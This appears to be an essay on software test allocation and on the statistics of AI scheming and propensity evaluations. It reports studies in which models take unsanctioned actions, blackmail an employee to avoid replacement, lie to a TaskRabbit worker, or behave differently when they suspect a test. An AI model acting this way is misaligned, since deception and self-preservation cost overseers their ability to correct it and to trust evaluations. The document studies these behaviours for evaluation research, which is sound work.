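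Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partition testing helps only when it puts extra tests where failures are likely. They proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on parts of a program that the least experienced programmer wrote, that have failed before, that changed late in the project or that make somebody uneasy. They also warned that such tests lose their value once programmers fix the faults that prompted them.

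### Why proportional allocation is safe

In *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, Weyuker and Jeng (1991) used algebra instead of simulations to show that partition testing can be much better or much worse than random testing. It does well if failures are concentrated in one group, and badly if they are spread thinly through groups that get few tests. They proved that it is at least as good as random testing when all groups have the same size and get the same number of tests, a condition testers can check in advance. In *On the Relationship Between Partition and Random Testing*, Chen and Yu (1994) extended this guarantee to groups of any size, provided that each gets tests in proportion to its size.

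The proof is short. Let W be a stratum's share of the target distribution and p its failure rate, and suppose testers make N independent runs. If they draw every run at random, a run passes with probability Σ W(1 − p), so the chance of seeing no failures is

[Σ W(1 − p)]ᴺ

With proportional allocation, a stratum gets NW runs, which all pass with probability (1 − p)ᴺᵂ. Multiplying over the strata gives the chance of seeing no failures:

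[Π (1 − p)ᵂ]ᴺ

Here Π means the product over all strata. The first bracket is the weighted arithmetic mean of the strata's pass rates, and the second is their weighted geometric mean. A geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean with the same weights, so proportional allocation is never more likely than random draws to miss every failure. The two designs are equally likely to miss them all only if every stratum has the same failure rate.

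(The inequality between the means comes from the shape of the logarithm. Its curve bends downwards, so the average of several numbers' logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of their average.)

The guarantee also holds for systems whose results vary from run to run, such as language models, as long as each run uses a freshly drawn situation. The proof applies to them because a stratum's failure rate can include both the differences between its situations and the randomness of a model's answers.

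The guaranteed gain is small, however. Both designs produce an average of NP failures in N runs, where P is the overall failure rate, and the chance of at least one failure cannot exceed this average. If NP is 1, random draws find a failure at least 63% of the time. Across all cases, proportional allocation never makes finding a failure more than about 1.6 times as likely, and the gain is usually much smaller. In the earlier example, the email assistant fails on 0.2% of ordinary mornings and 5% of stressful ones, which make up a tenth of the total. With 100 runs, random draws find a failure 49.5% of the time and proportional allocation 50.0%. Testers who spent all 100 runs on stressful mornings would find one 99.4% of the time.

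Chen, Tse and Yu (2001) explain in *Proportional sampling strategy* that no other allocation has the same guarantee. Suppose a stratum gets fewer runs than its share but contains all the failures, which are rare. The chance of finding one is roughly the number of runs in that stratum multiplied by its failure rate. Random draws would give the stratum more runs on average, so they would be more likely to find a failure.

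### Putting the guarantee into practice

Testers often cannot allocate runs in exact proportion to stratum size, because a stratum cannot get half a run. Chen and colleagues recommend giving every stratum one run, then giving each further run to the stratum with the fewest runs for its size. When allocations in simulations were as close to proportional as whole numbers allow, about 99% of them beat random draws on average.

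Testers can also keep dividing the strata until each has the same size and gets one run. By the same proof, this never lowers the chance of finding a failure. For the email assistant, they could sort the available mornings by number of messages, cut the list into N equal blocks and draw one morning from each. In an experiment with errors deliberately inserted into published programs, this kind of design improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average, with gains ranging from statistically insignificant to 27%.

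Ntafos objected in 1998 that proportional allocation only enforces what random sampling does on average, and so makes a stronger method behave like a weaker one. Chen and colleagues replied that partition testing is not always stronger and therefore needs a guarantee, and that a plan can ensure at least one run in every stratum, whereas random draws may miss a small one. They recommend proportional allocation to testers who know nothing about where failures are, and do not claim it is the best design for anyone else.

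*PSALM* (Zhou, Poon et al., 2025) extends the guarantee to **metamorphic testing**, which checks whether several outputs are consistent with each other when nobody knows the correct answer to each. For example, a program that calculates sines should give the same result for 10° and 370°. For the email assistant, testers could reorder the inbox and check that the crucial message still gets through. Each metamorphic test is a group of related runs, so the older proof does not apply directly.

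The team proved that proportional allocation is still never worse than random selection, however testers divide the inputs. In one example, inputs from −180° to 180° fall into ranges of 90°, 90° and 180°, so twelve starting angles split into three, three and six. In experiments with eight ordinary programs and 184 deliberately faulty versions, the method generally found faults more effectively than existing ways of choosing tests. The proof would cover a language model whose runs are independent, but the experiments do not show how large the gain would be for such a model.

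### Ten runs in two strata

Testers who depart from proportional allocation are betting on where the failures are. Suppose that one stratum makes up 90% of the target distribution and another makes up 10%, and that testers can do only ten runs. The table shows the probability of seeing at least one failure in two scenarios.

| Where the system fails | Random draws | Proportional (9 and 1) | Equal (5 and 5) |
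|---|---|---|---|
| In 10% of runs in the large stratum, never in the small one | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| In half the runs in the small stratum, never in the large one | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

Compared with proportional allocation, the equal split loses 20 percentage points in the first world and gains 47 in the second. Testers should split the runs equally if they think the second world is more than about 30% likely to be the real one.

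Splitting runs equally across strata can work well even when testers don't suspect any particular stratum. Suppose one stratum contains nearly all situations, nine others are tiny, and each stratum independently has a 1% chance of being one where the system always fails. Ten random runs would almost all land in the large stratum and repeat the same test, so they would find a failure only about 1% of the time. One run in each stratum would find at least one failure 9.6% of the time. Chen and colleagues cite a general result by Gutjahr (1999). If k strata have uncertain failure rates with the same expected value, partition testing can be up to k times as likely as random testing to find a failure.

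Gutjahr's result is compatible with the guarantee for proportional allocation, because the guarantee covers the worst case and his result averages over many possible cases. The result depends on the assumption that a rare kind of situation is as likely to be faulty as a common one. That is plausible if developers have paid less attention to the rare situations, but less plausible if testers created the tiny strata simply by combining many factors.

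### When careful choices take too long

Even a perfect division of the inputs may not be worth the time it takes. In *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* (2014), Böhme and Paul imagined an ideal method that divides a program's inputs into groups in which either every input fails or none does, and then tests each group exactly once. Each test takes c times as long as a random one, because the tester has to analyse the program first.

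Suppose there are 100 groups of equal size and c is 2. In the time needed for 80 random tests, the ideal method checks 40 groups, while random testing reaches about 55. In the time needed for 160 random tests, both methods reach about 80 groups. After that, the ideal method is ahead because random tests mostly fall in groups already reached.

Böhme and Paul also derived a limit that applies to groups of any size. If testers want to check groups that together contain a share x of all inputs, the ideal method can be faster on average only if c is below roughly

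1 / (ex − ex²)

where e is about 2.718. For 90% of inputs, the limit is 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, an ideal one must take less than 41. For 99% of inputs, the limit is about 37. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (2015), they added a hybrid method that starts with random tests and switches once systematic ones would discover more per unit of time. Across 24,000 simulations, it did about as well as the better of the two methods, or better.

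The calculation assumes that one test settles whether a group is faulty, which is not true of language models, but the comparison of effort still applies. If a coding agent works for an hour on every task, a few minutes spent choosing a better task hardly change c. If each run takes a second and an expert needs an afternoon to write a scenario, c is in the thousands. Random draws from existing conversations are then usually better, unless the expert's scenario is far more likely to expose a failure.

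### Whether similar situations fail together

A tester's expectations are useful only if situations that look alike tend to fail together. In ordinary software they often do. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing*, report that inputs that cause failures form continuous regions, such as strips or blocks, more often than scattered points. Adaptive random testing uses this pattern by drawing several candidate tests at random and running the one farthest from the tests that have already passed. Chen and colleagues describe a trial in which this method clearly reduced the number of tests needed on nine of twelve programs, by up to 50%. It gave no significant improvement on the other three, whose failures were scattered.

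With a language model, it is harder to tell which situations are close together. Libert and colleagues found that even paraphrases can produce opposite behaviour, so a tester who treats paraphrases as neighbours would overestimate how well one passing test predicts the results of the others.

### Generated tests and damaged agents

In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, Yadav (2026) tested whether an evaluation would detect defects with known causes. Yadav damaged a customer-service agent for an airline in seven ways, for example by removing a tool or deleting a rule from its instructions. A language model read the airline's policy, extracted 30 requirements and wrote three scenarios for each: an ordinary request, an edge case and an awkward but harmless one. An existing benchmark supplied 50 scenarios written by people.

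A defect counted as detected if the pass rate fell by more than ten percentage points and the 95% interval excluded zero. The 90 generated scenarios detected one of the seven defects, and the 50 human-written ones detected none.

One reason is that a defect may affect only a few scenarios. Twelve of the 90 generated scenarios involved cancelling a reservation, and the undamaged agent passed eight of them. Removing the cancellation tool could therefore lower the overall pass rate by at most 8/90, or 8.9 points, which is below the threshold. Among those twelve scenarios, the pass rate fell by 67 points. The generator had written tests that exposed the defect, but averaging their results with those of the other 78 scenarios hid the drop.

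In the human-written set, the agent lost all three of its passes on tasks that needed the tool, but its total rose from 25 to 27 out of 50 because other results changed. Yadav repeated the affected tasks and found that the damaged agent failed all 21 repeats and that two of the three original passes were probably luck.

The defect that the generated scenarios did detect was an instruction to transfer every customer to a human. The pass rate fell by 14 points because the instruction changed the agent's behaviour in many conversations besides the nine scenarios, out of 90, that mentioned transfers. A tester would have expected a small effect from so few scenarios. In a similar test with a retail agent, the pass rate fell by 17 points, although none of the human-written tasks that Yadav ran was listed as connected with transfers.

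Another defect, a deleted rule about cancellations, raised the pass rate when a tester would expect it to fall. It rose by 31 points on the 13 human-written tasks the defect affected, because the original agent had been refusing too many requests.

Varying the scenarios helped somewhat. Subsets of 30 ordinary requests detected none of the defects, while mixed subsets of 30 detected the transfer defect in 5 of 20 draws. These experiments were small, with one example of each defect and mostly one run per scenario. The intervals for the human-written tasks extended about 15 points on each side, so those tasks would often have missed a ten-point fall wherever it occurred. The transfer results are still good evidence that a list of requirements can be a poor predictor of where a defect will appear.

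### Damaged pictures and misspelled questions

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) could check testers' expectations more directly because they ran every combination on their list. They gave four vision-language models 1,500 questions about pictures. They damaged the pictures in five ways, such as blurring, and the questions in five ways, such as adding typos, each at four strengths. Each question therefore had one undamaged version, 40 with only the picture or only the text damaged, and 400 with both damaged. The study collected about 2.6 million answers.

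The two Qwen models failed at least one combination on 26% to 29% of the questions where they had passed all 40 single tests, although an engineer might reasonably expect a model that passes the single tests to handle the combinations too. Across all the questions where they had passed the single tests, the models failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests. That is an average of fewer than ten failures among the 400 combinations for each affected question, so the average pass rate would make the problem look negligible.

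Even among questions that also passed all 25 combinations of damage at maximum strength, 11% to 14% failed a milder combination. In one case, slight blurring and mild character errors together changed a model's answer from "Black" to "Brown", although it had passed every maximum-strength test. When the team repeated the failed tests, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of comparable passing tests changed result. Random variation between runs therefore cannot explain most of these failures.

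The expectation that severe damage causes more failures was still useful. The team compared ways of choosing 25 combinations for each question and measured how many of the affected questions each would find:

| How testers choose the 25 combinations | Affected Qwen questions found |
|---|---|
| Those that most often caused failures in other models | about 80% |
| The most severe first | 65–68% |
| A pairwise covering array | 53–57% |

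Choosing the most severe combinations also beat drawing them uniformly at random, so intuition about severity helped, though less than records of other models' failures. The learned order was tested on pictures that had played no part in creating it, so it had not simply memorised the failures. However, it had an advantage because the test used the same kinds of damage. The models were also small, with at most eight billion parameters, and the failure patterns of frontier models may overlap less.

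Researchers have also tried to guide tests by looking inside neural networks. **Neuron coverage** measures how many of a network's units a set of tests activates, much as engineers measure how many lines of an ordinary program their tests run. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on this and related measures. The methods assume that tests which exercise more of a model's behaviour are more likely to reveal errors, but the review lists the link between such coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem. Wan and Wang cite an evaluation in which increasing neuron coverage did not align with finding defects effectively, so they judged each set of tests by the failures it found.

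### What testers need to know before they split runs unequally

To find at least one failure, testers need to know which stratum has the higher failure rate, which may not be the one with more failures. If the email assistant fails on 0.6% of ordinary mornings and 2% of stressful ones, and ordinary mornings are nine times as common, they account for 73% of the failures. But a run on a stressful morning is more than three times as likely to fail. With two strata, moving runs from the proportional split towards the stratum with the higher rate always raises the chance of seeing a failure, and moving them the other way always lowers it.

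Testers seldom know the rates, but a modest suspicion can be enough. Suppose that all the failures are in one of the two strata, that they are rare, and that the overall failure rate is the same wherever they are. Giving the small stratum extra runs then pays if the probability that it contains the failures is greater than its share of the target distribution. If stressful mornings make up 10% of the total and testers think there is a 20% chance that the failures are there, an equal split is about 44% more likely than a proportional one to find a failure. If the true chance is only 5%, an equal split is about 22% less likely to find one. (The threshold in the ten-run example was 30% partly because failures in the small stratum were so common there that the later runs added little.)

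Regardless of where failures are likely, testers may also have reason to split runs unequally because failures can do more harm in some strata than in others. Chen and colleagues cite a result by Tsoukalas, Duran and Ntafos (1993) for tests that find no failures. The upper limit on expected harm is lowest when each stratum gets runs in proportion to its share multiplied by the harm a failure does there. If a lost message does ten times as much harm on a stressful morning, stressful mornings should get about 53% of the runs instead of the 10% that matches their share.

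When the split depends on a guess about failures, testers can check the guess by drawing some runs at random and comparing the failure rates inside and outside the suspected stratum. For rare failures this may take too many runs, and results from earlier models are then the best available guide. Those results can go out of date, as Hamlet and Taylor warned about tests based on known faults. If developers have trained a new model to avoid its predecessor's failures, testers who rely on the old results may focus on situations that the new model handles well.

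## Do results from targeted tests hold in ordinary use?

Testers who correctly guess where a system fails still have to work out what the failures mean for ordinary users. If they rewrite a scenario until the email assistant suppresses the crucial message in 20% of runs, it doesn't follow that customers will lose a fifth of their messages. Many supporters of targeted tests therefore rely on comparisons instead of rates. If a stated goal raises the odds of suppression in an artificial office, it may do so in real ones too. The propensity study by Järviniemi and colleagues is a large test of this approach, and the team also recorded in detail where it might fail.

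### The model behind the odds ratios

The team fitted a logistic model. If p is the probability that a language model takes an unsanctioned action in a given run, then

log[p / (1 − p)] = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂

Here b sets the odds for one language model in one scenario, and each c depends on the level of one of the twelve factors. Adding a number to the logarithm of the odds multiplies the odds. If a model misbehaves in 5% of runs, its odds of misbehaving are 1 to 19. A stated goal with an odds ratio of 1.5 raises the rate to 7.3%, and a goal conflict with the same odds ratio then raises it to 10.6%.

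When the team combined several models and scenarios, each pairing of model and scenario kept its own b, but all pairings shared the same c values. The combined estimates therefore describe an average effect and treat it as equal for every pairing. The team used HiBayES software for a Bayesian analysis, which started with a bell curve for each c, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and updated the curves with the data. If a factor has little data, its estimate stays close to the starting curve.

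Six of the factors, such as a threat to replace the model, were "strategic", meaning that they changed what the model could gain from misbehaving. The other six included instructions, the date and the amount of irrelevant material. To compare the two groups, the team measured how much each improved a statistical model's fit to the data. For example, if the strategic factors alone improve the fit by 60 units, the others alone by 50, and all twelve together by 100, then the strategic factors add 60 units when they are added first and 50 when they are added second. Their share is the average, 55 of the 100 units, or 55%. For most of the AI models compared, the share was between 30% and 70%. UK AISI warns that the split is somewhat arbitrary, since a different list of factors could have changed it.

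The largest effects came from stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions not to do anything people would disapprove of, and instructions about acting independently. When stated goals or goal conflicts had a clear effect on one model in one scenario, the effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Whether the unsanctioned action could succeed made little difference, which is some evidence that the models were not carefully pursuing outcomes. However, the scenarios often indicated only subtly whether the action could succeed, so the models may have missed it.

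More capable models also seemed more sensitive to goal conflicts, but much of this trend came from one scenario, in which a user asks the assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Not sending the email counts as unsanctioned. When there was a goal conflict, recent Claude models often asked the user for confirmation first, which they rarely did otherwise. When the team left out this scenario and three others with debatable scoring, the effects of stated goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models. Since removing four of eleven scenarios changed these effects so much, they could easily change again in a real office.

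### Drawing some levels more often

Järviniemi and colleagues drew the factors independently but gave higher probability to levels they expected to produce more unsanctioned behaviour. The table shows the five factors that have two levels. The last column gives the number of runs needed to match the precision of an even split, if outcomes are equally variable at both levels.

| Factor | More common level | Less common level | Runs needed relative to an even split |
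|---|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | Present (89%) | Absent (11%) | 2.6 times |
| Unsanctioned action would work | Yes (85%) | No (15%) | 2.0 times |
| Irrelevant material | Plenty (80%) | Little (20%) | 1.6 times |
| Goal conflict | Present (75%) | Absent (25%) | 1.3 times |
| Human review of actions | None (75%) | Implied (25%) | 1.3 times |

This is the penalty for rare levels calculated earlier. In return, the team saw more unsanctioned behaviour. When estimating an odds ratio, the information in each run is proportional to p(1 − p), so raising a rate from 1% to 2% nearly doubles that information, which would be enough to cancel the penalty for an 85/15 split.

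Skewing the draws can reduce the number of runs needed because each skewed factor raises the base rate of failure for all the others. Suppose ten two-level factors each multiply the odds of a rare failure by 1.5. If testers draw the worse level of each in 80% of runs instead of 50%, they will see about three times as many failures. They can then estimate each factor's effect with about a third fewer runs, even though uneven splits make each estimate less precise for a given number of failures. But if each factor multiplies the odds by only 1.1, they will see only 1.3 times as many failures and need about a quarter more runs than with even splits. Skewing therefore helps only if testers guess correctly which levels matter. The 85/15 factor, whether the action would work, turned out to have little effect.

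Targeting can also push a failure rate too high. In a scenario about reviewing transcripts for cheating, Llama 3.3 70B took the unsanctioned action in 7,107 of 7,118 runs. Because only 11 runs avoided it, they contain about as much information on the odds ratios as a sample with only 11 failures. Many models in this scenario had simply failed to read all the transcripts.

The number of runs per pairing of model and scenario also varied, from 122 to 9,844. The team gave more runs to pairings where it expected extra runs to reduce uncertainty most, much as Neyman allocation does for strata, so pairings in which nothing happened usually received fewer.

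### What more than 600,000 runs left uncertain

In 74 of the 253 pairings, the team saw no unsanctioned behaviour. These pairings averaged about 890 runs each, compared with about 3,100 for the others. The smallest had 122 runs of o1, so by the 3/n rule its true rate could be as high as about 2.5%. A pairing with no cases also provides almost no evidence about what raises or lowers the rate, because an odds ratio cannot be calculated when both levels of a factor have zero cases. GPT-5 took an unsanctioned action in only one of the eleven scenarios, so nearly all the study's evidence about what affects its rate comes from that scenario.

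Even pairings with some cases can be uninformative on their own. An average pairing has about 2,500 runs, so a rate of 1% would give about 25 cases. If the rate did not depend on whether the action would work, about four of those cases would fall in the 15% of runs where it would not. The 95% interval for the odds ratio would then run from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate, which is far too wide to detect an odds ratio of 1.5. Pooling the pairings narrows the interval but assumes that the effect is the same in all of them.

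Six of the 23 models had so few informative cases that the team left them out of the comparison between strategic and non-strategic factors. For these models, there was more than a 5% chance that the fitted factors explained the data no better than no factors, and the estimates mostly reflected the starting curves. The rule is reasonable, but it limits the published comparison to models that misbehaved often enough, and in enough different conditions, to be measured.

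The study provides even less evidence about interactions, which take much more testing to measure than main effects. Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether the action's success mattered more with a stated goal, without human review, or with certain instructions about reasoning. They found no significant interactions and did not look further, partly because they expected most interactions to be small and to average out across models and scenarios.

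Another of their checks suggests that the twelve main effects leave out a lot. For a few pairings, they ran randomly chosen configurations 30 times each to estimate how well anyone could predict the outcome from the configuration. On average, a logistic model with the twelve factors and scenario-specific features achieved about half of the possible improvement in prediction. A model with the twelve factors alone often achieved much less. Interactions could explain some of the rest, but in at least one case the gap probably came from a random choice of transcripts, which neither model included.

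### Rewriting a scenario until something happens

The team had to rewrite its scenarios because the first versions usually produced no unsanctioned behaviour. This creates a risk of **circular analysis**, in which researchers use the same data to choose what to study and to draw conclusions about it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) gives an example from neuroscience. If researchers group neurons by how active they were at the start, the quiet ones will tend to look more active later and the busy ones less active, even if the measurements are pure noise. This is **regression to the mean**, which happens because extreme measurements are usually due partly to luck, so later measurements tend to be closer to the average.

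The same can happen with the email assistant. Suppose testers write twenty versions of a scenario, all with a threat to replace the assistant, and run each one 50 times. The true suppression rate is 5% in every version, with or without the threat. On average, the highest measured rate among the twenty versions will be about 11%. If the testers compare that result with new runs without the threat, the new runs will show a rate of about 5%, and the threat will seem to have doubled the rate.

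Makin and Orban de Xivry recommend using one set of data to choose what to test and another to test it. Here, new runs of the chosen version with the threat would also show about 5%, and the false effect would disappear.

However, separate data may not solve the problem that Järviniemi and colleagues describe. In their example, researchers start with a scenario in which a model is threatened with discontinuation, rewrite it until the model misbehaves, and then remove the threat. The misbehaviour becomes less common, and the researchers conclude that the model wants to preserve itself. But they selected each change because it worked with the threat present. Some may work less well without it, for reasons that have nothing to do with self-preservation.

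A second calculation shows why new runs don't help. Suppose the twenty versions' true rates with and without the threat both vary around 10%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points and a correlation of 0.5 between them. Averaged over all versions, the threat has no effect. But the version with the highest rate under threat will have a true rate of about 17.5% with the threat and 13.7% without it. New runs will confirm this gap because it is real, but it exists only because the testers picked the version for its high rate under threat.

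The team's main safeguard was to test its changes on randomly drawn configurations instead of the one most likely to produce misbehaviour. In this example, testers who judged each version on an even mix of runs with and without the threat would raise both rates equally, and the false gap would average zero. The team also tested changes on randomly chosen models, because the scenarios might otherwise have suited one model's weaknesses and made it look worse than the rest.

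The skewed draws weaken the first safeguard. In the study, three quarters of runs contained some kind of threat. If the testers in the example judged their versions on that mix, a false gap of about two points would remain. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that skewed draws increase this risk but don't consider it a major limitation. They may be right, since they needed only a couple of changes in some scenarios and the two-point gap depends on invented numbers. However, they could not measure the remaining bias, because they would have needed effects from versions they had not selected for misbehaviour.

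These safeguards make comparisons within the scenarios fairer, but they don't make the scenarios more typical of ordinary use. The team says the results come from environments "specifically optimised to surface unsanctioned behaviour".

### When reweighting restores an average

If skewed draws are the only problem, testers can still estimate an average. The study's draw probabilities and transcripts are public, so if a configuration appears twice as often in some company as in the study, anyone can give its runs double weight, as in importance sampling. Because every listed configuration had some chance of being drawn, the weighted average is unbiased for any mix of the listed configurations within a scenario.

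The estimate may be very imprecise, though. Suppose that, at one company, goal conflicts occur 5% of the time, threats to the AI occur 5% of the time, and people review 75% of the AI's actions, all independently. The study used 75%, 75% and 25%. After reweighting for these three factors, 2,500 runs would give only about as much precision as 80 runs sampled at the company's own rates. Correcting for more factors would reduce that number further. The testers could instead use the fitted logistic model to predict the company's rate. This would be more precise, but it would require the main effects to be right and the interactions to be negligible.

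Järviniemi and colleagues used weights for a different purpose: to make every model count equally and to keep three variants of one scenario from counting as three scenarios. In one group of six models, o1 had about 11,000 runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 28,000, so each o1 run counted about two and a half times as much. The team calls this "somewhat unprincipled". Giving a run more weight adds no information, so the intervals may be too narrow. A better statistical model would let each language model's sensitivities vary between scenarios, but the team had too few scenarios to estimate this precisely.

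None of these weights can convert the study's results into a rate for ordinary use, because that requires knowing how often each situation occurs in practice. Nobody has a record of how often office assistants face both a goal conflict and a chance to hide a message. Järviniemi and colleagues note that there is no standard distribution to use instead, because even assigning equal chances depends on which options someone lists.

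Weights also cannot correct for situations that had no chance of being drawn. The email testers who ran only handover mornings, for example, could not correct for failures on other days. In this study, such situations include the early versions of the scenarios, which the team had replaced. Testers who keep their early runs can at least use the 3/n rule to put an upper limit on the failure rate in those versions. Samples of past traffic have a similar problem. Williams and colleagues warn that even skewed sampling with a correction would miss failures that arise from a new model's abilities if old conversations never prompt the model to use them.

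An odds ratio could avoid some of these difficulties. If the logistic model were exact, a stated goal would multiply the odds by the same amount at any base rate and in any mix of configurations, so testers would not need to know the target distribution. This is the best argument for expecting effects to hold in ordinary use when rates do not. But the effects did not hold well even across the study's own scenarios. Strategic factors explained very different shares of the behaviour in the chip-purchase scenario and the three about selecting messages for a chief executive, although these scenarios had similar themes and structure.

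### When a model recognises the test

Weights adjust how much each situation counts, which only works if the model would behave the same way in that situation outside a test. If the model recognises the test and changes its behaviour, the recorded outcome doesn't show what it would do in ordinary use, and weighting can't correct that.

Claude Opus 4.5 said it was being tested, or might be, in 30% of the 6,794 transcripts that Järviniemi and colleagues checked. In one scenario, the rate was 69%. The team considered measuring how these suspicions affected misbehaviour, but the data did not provide strong evidence.

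Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 full transcripts from standard tests and real conversations and asked whether each came from a test. Depending on the test, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real conversations. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, seemed to drive most of its judgements. GPT-5.2's reasoning also mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment test runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. When the team replayed conversations from real traffic, every measure of test recognition was within a factor of 2.6 of the figure for real conversations.

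The first of these results shows only that a model can tell the difference when asked. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique of this kind of research, that sorting transcripts is not the same as knowing that one is being tested. Suspicions that a model raises unprompted are better evidence, but a model might also recognise a test without mentioning it.

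A model's recognition that it may be in a test can bias the result in either direction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which examines the model's part in a security incident at UK AISI, distinguishes two cases. A model that thinks the websites it reaches are simulated may take actions it would avoid if they were real, so the test may overstate the danger. A model that thinks its alignment is being tested may behave better than usual, so the test may understate the danger. Most of the models tested considered, in a majority of runs, whether internet services were simulated.

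*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* counted a run even if the model only raised the possibility, so not all of these models were convinced.

Dropping the runs in which a model voices suspicion may not remove the bias. Suppose half the scenarios are blatant and half are subtle. If it suspected nothing, the model would misbehave in 20% of blatant runs and 2% of subtle ones, an average of 11%. But it recognises 60% of the blatant runs as tests and behaves well in them, so the measured rate is 5%. If testers drop the recognised runs, the rate rises only to 7.1%, because most of the remaining runs are subtle. Restoring the blatant scenarios to half the total weight would bring the rate back to 11%. This correction works only if every suspicion is visible in the transcript and if the suspicious and unsuspicious runs of a scenario are otherwise alike.

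The cause of a model's suspicion also matters. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish suspicion caused by the environment, such as a tool that returns obviously fake results, from suspicion caused by the task. The first kind makes a test less representative because real tools would not provoke it. But an unusual task may make a model just as suspicious in real use, so a test whose tasks match those in use can still be a fair guide to behaviour.

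To separate the two, the team built an imitation of the coding product Claude Code and ran it on summaries of tasks that UK AISI staff had given the real Claude Code. When the team showed models an imitation transcript alongside a real one, the best model picked out the imitation only 62% of the time and most did worse than chance, so the environment was fairly convincing. When the same environment included chances to sabotage safety research, models could tell its transcripts from real ones more easily, so the tasks themselves must have provided many of the clues.

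Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested. They caution that a model might sabotage research only when it is very confident that nobody will catch it. If a model may suspect that it is being tested, its behavior in the test is poor evidence of what it would do when it had that confidence.

### What one case can prove

Researchers disagree about how much a deliberately elicited failure proves. The argument is mostly about **scheming**, or covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee that signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange between the chimpanzee Nim and his trainers,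 and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs.

The critics argue that many scheming studies have a similar weakness. GPT-4 lied to a TaskRabbit worker to get help with a CAPTCHA, but a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the browser. In other studies, researchers give a model two conflicting instructions, and it sometimes follows the more alarming one. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing a harmless version, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert and then telling it that another is better. If the model wavers just as much over desserts, wavering over its own shutdown is poor evidence that it wants to survive.

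They also single out an Anthropic study in which a model blackmailed an employee to avoid being replaced. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes the study's lead author, Aengus Lynch, on how the researchers closed off the model's alternatives. If the model tried to email the chief executive, for example, they added a line saying the chief executive was on a plane. Lynch wanted the demonstration to be as shocking as possible, and points out that the model could still have accepted being replaced. Evan Hubinger, another researcher on the study, says they made it very clear that the scenario did not represent normal use.

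Lynch and Hubinger have a good defence if the claim is that a model never resorts to blackmail. One genuine case disproves it, however many versions the researchers tried first, and gives the developer something to fix. Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can reveal worst cases but want to know whether they can be repeated. A tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out may be cheating or mistaken, and only a pattern of calls can settle which. Repeating the scenario many times would answer part of this objection by showing that the behaviour was not a fluke, but it would not show how often anyone outside the laboratory would meet the conditions that produced it.

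In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, Mayne says that a demonstration shows a threat is worth studying. Measurements of how often the threat occurs in realistic conditions, and how hard it is to elicit, then help decide how much money and effort it deserves. Mayne thinks frightening demonstrations probably attract more resources than they misdirect, but worries that exaggeration will make the field lose credibility. On this view, the blackmail study was useful for showing that a threat is worth studying, but researchers should not use its rates to rank that threat against others.

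The twelve-factor study was partly a response to this critique. Järviniemi and colleagues varied the factors independently across many scenarios, which supplied the control conditions that an anecdote lacks. They still could not say why a goal conflict increased unsanctioned behaviour. UK AISI suggests that a model might be pursuing its own goals, or that the conflict might just draw its attention to the chance to delete a message. The two explanations could lead to different predictions for an office where the conflict exists but nobody mentions it.

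### Replacing test material with real material

Researchers can test directly whether a result carries over by replacing one artificial part of a test with its real counterpart. In 2026, Hopman and colleagues did this with prompt snippets, short passages added to an agent's instructions, in four settings where agents had opportunities to scheme. According to a summary by Elstner, one of the researchers, scheming rates were close to zero without added snippets. Snippets that the team wrote to encourage agency and goal pursuit could produce high rates of scheming, but snippets taken from the instructions of real agent products rarely did.

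This is good evidence against applying the high rates to current products. It also matters for interpreting odds ratios, because the effect of the factor level "the prompt encourages agency" depended on whether the text came from a tester or a product. An average over the testers' snippets would have greatly overstated the effect of the product snippets. The result has limits, since a company or user could write a more forceful prompt at any time, and the testers' snippets show what might happen if they did.

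Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, replaced the setting instead. They gave Google's Gemini models coding tasks in the company's own alignment research code, with opportunities to pursue goals of their own. The models did not scheme unprompted, but they sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage when the prompt encouraged agency or gave them a hidden goal. They seldom recognised the tests, and when they did, it was usually because of the prompts that encouraged agency. Such prompts can therefore both raise the rate of misbehaviour and reveal the test, which makes the resulting rates especially hard to interpret.

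A company with usage data can also check its targeted tests against what happens after release. OpenAI's deliberately hard conversations predicted the direction of large changes little better than chance. Williams and colleagues also tried to use the scores to estimate rates in real use. For each kind of disallowed content, they fitted a line relating earlier models' scores on the hard conversations to their real rates, with both on logarithmic scales. They then used the line to predict GPT-5.4's rate.

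The converted scores were closer to the real rate than the replayed random conversations in three of the five categories where that rate changed by less than half between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The random conversations were closer in all four categories with larger changes. Each conversion line was based on at most three earlier models, so data from more releases might improve the conversion. But it assumes that the relationship between hard cases and ordinary ones stays the same from one model to the next, and a new model may change that relationship just when a developer most needs a forecast.
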